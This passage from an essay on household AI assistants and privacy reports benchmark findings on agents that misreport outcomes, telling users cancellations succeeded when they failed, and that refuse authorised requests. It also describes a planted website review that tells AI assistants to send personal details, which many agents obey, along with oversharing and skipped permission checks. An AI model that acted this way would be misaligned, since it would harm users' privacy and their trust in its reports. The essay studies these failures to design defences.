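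*SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) tested whether current models can do this sort of work. Each test gave an agent a task, such as booking a flight or switching a phone plan, along with the user's standing instructions, a dated record of past preferences and 12 personal details, including an invented health condition. A simulated website offered six options. The right choice was the cheapest one that met the user's requirement. A tempting alternative also met it and had the highest rating, but cost 10–25% more. In some tests, no suitable option was within budget, and the agent had to say so and buy nothing.

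To succeed, an agent had to place the right order, share only what the service needed, ask for permission where the user had required it, and report truthfully. An agent could do well by asking about every step, so Liu also counted unnecessary questions. Liu ran each of 192 situations once in a plain version and once in each of nine variants. Each variant changed a single feature, so any difference in behaviour came from that feature.

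Liu tested 17 open-weight models, whose success rates ranged from 2% to 82%. The best, Google's Gemma-4-31B, asked almost no unnecessary questions. A simple rule-based program succeeded every time, so the tasks were possible, although real websites are less predictable. The models used little or no extended reasoning, and stronger commercial models might do better.

| Change to the website | What Liu measured | Without the change | With it |
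|---|---|---|---|
| Two "recommended" but unnecessary fields on the form | Agent sent a detail that the service didn't need | 2.4% | 58% |
| A review telling AI assistants to send personal details | At least one of those details reached the seller | 0.7% | 41% |
| A "Sponsored" and "Best match" label on the dearer option | Agent booked that option | 11% | 12% |
| A countdown and a warning of scarcity | Agent booked that option | 11% | 14% |

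The sponsored label had little effect, which is encouraging, but this was probably partly because the instructions told the agent to take the cheapest suitable option. In the flight experiments, a similar rule in the customer's message nearly eliminated sponsored recommendations. Without such a rule, the agent might be easier to influence.

The results for personal details are worse. An agent could keep Margaret from buying an overpriced powder and still tell the shop about her joints because a form had a field for it. In 22% of the plain tests, agents also sent details without asking when the user wanted to be asked first. The service nearly always needed the detail, so the seller was entitled to it, but the user lost the chance to refuse.

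Liu tried two defences on two of the models. Giving them a checklist of what the test measured raised their success rates by 9 and 5 points. A firewall that hid promotional labels, reviews and optional form fields raised them by 5 and 4 points, although the 4-point gain was statistically uncertain. The firewall was much better at preventing oversharing, which fell from 8.8% to 0.3% for one model and from 9.9% to 2.9% for the other, but it couldn't make an agent ask for permission.

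Agents could also help people leave a vendor. Liu had them try to cancel subscriptions while the website offered discounts and pauses. When the user had ruled out such offers in advance, no agent accepted one in 1,343 attempts. Without that instruction, agents accepted an offer or a pause in 168 attempts, nearly all of them by three models. With and without the instruction, agents failed to cancel a total of 440 times, and in 184 of those cases they told the user they had succeeded. If this happened to Helen, she might not find out she was still subscribed until her next bank statement.

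An agent can also be too cautious. In Loyal Agents' *Loyal Agent Evals*, a set of 47 scenarios, the model sometimes refused requests it had the authority to carry out. If the family's own agent kept doing that, they would soon go back to the vendors' assistants.

### Who controls the family's agent?

*SovereignPA-Bench* has one user, whose latest instruction counts. In the family's kitchen, the latest instruction may come from somebody else, so the rule that lets Margaret change her mind would also let Adam override her.

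A shared agent could also increase the administrator's power. Helen can now read the kitchen speaker's history, and Imran can read the display's. If Imran set up a single agent for the whole house, he could read both. The agent might hold Helen's email, Margaret's medical questions and Adam's messages. The family would have protected itself from three companies, but Imran would have a fuller record than any of them had.

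Giving everyone a personal agent would avoid this, because Margaret's agent wouldn't share her questions and Helen couldn't inspect it. But five agents could issue conflicting commands to the same thermostat, and Leila would still need an adult to run hers. A more practical arrangement might be a shared agent for heating, lights and the family calendar, with separate ones for private questions and shopping.

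The term "household-owned" doesn't specify who in the household controls the agent. Residents would need to agree on who can change its instructions, who can read its memory and how someone can leave with their own data, because otherwise whoever installed the agent would control it.

### Processing speech at home

Some of the family's requests don't need to involve a vendor. A computer in the house can interpret "turn off the bedroom light" and send the command over the home network. Because the retailer never receives the recording, it can't keep it, infer anything from the voice, or use it in new ways if its privacy policy changes. The command also works when the internet connection is down.

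*AdaHome* (Lim, Li and Stein, 2026) tested how well local processing works with a three-billion-parameter model, tiny by current standards, on a type of computer that costs about £200–300. The system first classifies each request by how clear it is. It acts on direct commands immediately, reasons briefly about hints such as "the room is too hot", and asks for confirmation when a request depends on taste. Before carrying anything out, it checks the model's answer against a list of real devices and permitted actions.

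| Type of request | Example | Success | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | "Turn on bedroom light" | 86.7% | 10.5 seconds |
| Indirect | "The room is too hot" | 86.7% | 13.3 seconds |
| Ambiguous | "I want to relax" | 88.9% | 14.5 seconds |

There were 30 requests of each type. On direct commands, *AdaHome* beat three other systems that ran the same small model and had success rates between 41% and 63%. It never switched on an extra device, but sometimes failed to switch on the right one. Another language model judged the indirect and ambiguous requests, and its judgments agreed well with people's on a sample of 48.

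Ten seconds is a long wait for a bedroom light. Lim and colleagues used typed requests, so a spoken version would also need time to recognise the words. A faster computer would reduce the delay, as would handling simple commands without a language model. The open-source platform Home Assistant can do this by matching common sentences to actions. It can also run speech recognition at home, and its makers sell a small voice device for the purpose.

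*AdaHome* learns people's habits by comparing a new request with similar past ones. Each past request gets the weight

similarity³ × e^(−0.1 × days since the request)

and the chance that a device should be on is the share of the total weight that comes from requests where it was on. The memory doesn't record who was speaking. Suppose Margaret asked to be comfortable a week ago and confirmed that she wanted the heater on, and Helen used the same words yesterday and wanted it off. Margaret's request now has a weight of 0.50 and Helen's 0.90, so when Margaret asks again, the system puts the chance that the heater should be on at 35%. The confirmation step would let her correct it, but Helen's next request could reverse the correction.

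In tests with one consistent user, the method reproduced a stable preference 87.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a system that added past requests to the model's prompt. The method handles only on/off settings, so it couldn't learn that Margaret likes 23°C.

The main drawback of a home system may be the work of running it. Somebody has to choose the hardware, install updates, keep backups and find out why the lights stopped responding. Home Assistant normally releases a new version every month, and an update can occasionally break the connection to a particular device. A family can pay for help or buy a ready-made box, but most would probably depend on one enthusiastic resident. Many smart homes are already divided between pilots and passengers in this way, and a home system would give the pilot more to do.

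Local processing also helps little when a request depends on something outside the house. The retailer needs to know that Margaret is buying washing powder, and a small model gives poor medical advice. A reasonable compromise is to handle device commands and sound detection at home and send other questions to a larger model as text, without the voice recording. The remote vendor would still receive sensitive information if she asked about blood in her urine, because the sensitive part is in the words.

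With this change, the retailer won't receive Dorota's test result if the speaker accidentally records it, but the recording may still be on a computer in her employers' cupboard. She probably cares more about keeping the result from her employers than from the retailer.

### Opening vendors' systems

Interoperability lets different companies' products work together, and data access lets people see their data or move it elsewhere. Both could make it easier to leave a vendor that gives bad advice. In the earlier game, half of the households that notice steering leave the vendor. If easier switching raised that share to 80%, steering would become unprofitable once the chance of noticing passed 42%, instead of 67%.

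The European Union has two laws that would help if the family lived there. Since September 2025, the Data Act has given the user of a connected product the right to obtain the data it generates. The user can also have the company that holds the data send it to another business, at no cost to the user and, where relevant and feasible, continuously. Manufacturers must design products that enter the market after 12 September 2026 so that users can get this data directly where possible.

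Helen could use these rights to send a year of heating records to a service that looks for savings. But the Act covers virtual assistants only as far as they interact with a connected product or a related service. It clearly covers a spoken command to the thermostat, but it may not cover Margaret's conversation about flats in Leeds. It also excludes what a company infers from the data. If the retailer had estimated how frail Margaret was, the family would have no right to that estimate under the Data Act.

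The Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms, known as gatekeepers, to let users move their data free of charge and bars them from favouring their own products in rankings. It covers a virtual assistant only once the European Commission designates that assistant. The Commission's first designations, in September 2023, included Amazon's marketplace but no virtual assistant. Shoppers therefore gained clearer protection when comparing products on Amazon's website than when hearing a single suggestion from a smart speaker.

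Like Matter, neither law decides whose command should win when two assistants control the same thermostat.

Easier sharing can also weaken privacy. A portability request creates another copy of the data, and in a shared home the copy describes several people. In a white paper on data portability, Facebook (2019) asked whether a transfer should be limited when the data concerns more than one person. After a separation, Imran could ask for months of records from a door lock still in his name and learn when Helen usually came home.

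The Data Act offers some protection against this: if the person requesting personal data isn't the person it describes, the company needs a valid legal ground under the GDPR to hand it over. But a lock often can't identify who opened the door, so its manufacturer may treat all the data as Imran's. The Act's definition of a user also favours him, because it centres on owning the product, having a contractual right to use it or receiving a related service. Margaret may not qualify in a house where Helen bought everything.

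Gatekeepers can't receive data through the Data Act's sharing right. Helen could send the heating records to a small energy company but not to Amazon, Apple or Google's parent company, Alphabet. This limits how much the right can add to the largest companies' profiles, but it also makes the right less useful to a family that already relies on those companies' assistants.

Vendors could reduce the risk further by separating settings from history. A new assistant needs the thermostat's schedule to take over, but it doesn't need a record of every time somebody turned up the heat at night. Balkin would also require platforms to open up only to services that accept the same fiduciary duties. With both limits, a family could switch assistants more easily without losing much privacy.

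### Separate permissions, enforced outside the model

Each of these remedies could include separate permissions for every resident. The Muses-Bench results were one reason to have ordinary software enforce such rules instead of the language model. Liu's agents provide another, because they skipped required questions even with the user's rules in front of them. A separate program could do the checking in five steps:

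1. The system identifies the person speaking, or treats them as unknown.
2. The program selects the information that this person may use and gives only that to the model. For Helen, this includes the family calendar and her own history, but not Margaret's.
3. The model interprets the request and proposes an action in a fixed format, such as setting the living room to 20°C.
4. The program checks the proposal against the household's rules. It then allows the action, refuses it or asks whoever needs to approve it, on that person's own phone.
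5. The program adds the decision to a log that the people affected can read.

Step 2 matters because a model can't reveal a history it never received. A check on the final action comes too late to protect a secret. If the model already had Margaret's questions, it could hint to Helen that her mother might not need the spare room for long.

Two studies provide some evidence for this approach. Liu's firewall, which worked outside the model, nearly eliminated one model's oversharing, and *AdaHome*'s list of permitted actions stops the model from inventing devices. Neither study tested permissions for several residents, and a home version would still need the code or phone check suggested earlier for purchases and private messages.

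Someone still has to write the program's rules. If Helen can give herself access to her mother's history by ticking a box, the separation protects Margaret only as long as Helen chooses not to look. A change that reduces someone's privacy should require that person's agreement. The program could also wait a day before making the change, so that someone who agreed under pressure could privately withdraw their agreement. Children would need different rules, and an adult's power to approve Leila's purchases shouldn't automatically include reading everything Adam asks.

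Running the program at home gives the best protection from a vendor but can give the worst protection from someone in the house. Helen can't alter the program if it runs on the retailer's servers, but the family then has to trust the retailer. If it runs on a home computer, the retailer can't interfere, but an administrator with full access to the machine may be able to change the rules or copy the files. Encrypting Margaret's history with a key on her phone would protect what the computer has stored, but it wouldn't stop a determined administrator from changing the software to record her next question.

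The automatic guest mode suggested earlier could benefit Dorota without requiring her to register. The program could let unknown speakers control lights and set timers without saving their words to the account. Processing her voice at home and deleting the sound immediately would be safest. Guest mode would not cover the camera, which needs separate rules on who may search for footage of her.

### Remedies and failures compared

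The table assumes that each remedy works about as well as the evidence and arguments above suggest.

| Remedy | Commercial steering | Conflicting assistants | Domination by the account holder | Unconsenting bystanders | Intimate inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of loyalty | Strong, if regulators can detect breaches | Little effect | Little effect, because it binds companies and not residents | Good in Balkin's version, doubtful in the model law | Limits how vendors use what they infer |
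| Household-owned agent | Helps, especially with clear instructions | Strong, if every command goes through it | Could make it worse | Little effect | Vendors learn less, but the agent's administrator may learn more |
| Local processing | Helps with home control, not with shopping | Helps, if one system controls the devices | Could make it worse | Keeps recordings from vendors but not from the household | Strong against vendors, weak against the administrator |
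| Interoperability and data access | Helps by making it easier to leave | Connects devices without settling priorities | Could make it worse if one person can export everyone's data | Little effect, or worse if recordings spread | Could make it worse without limits on sharing |
| Separate permissions outside the model | Little effect on biased advice | Can apply a rule the family has agreed | Strong, if the administrator can't change the rules alone | Helps if unknown speakers get protection by default | Limits which residents hear an inference, not what a vendor infers |

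If the family adopted the first four remedies together, the retailer would recommend the best powder, the family's agent would give shops only the information they needed, device commands would stay in the house, and Helen could change vendors in an afternoon. But even if every company kept its promises, Helen could still open the history and find out that her mother was looking at flats in Leeds, and Imran could still ask what Dorota had done all afternoon.
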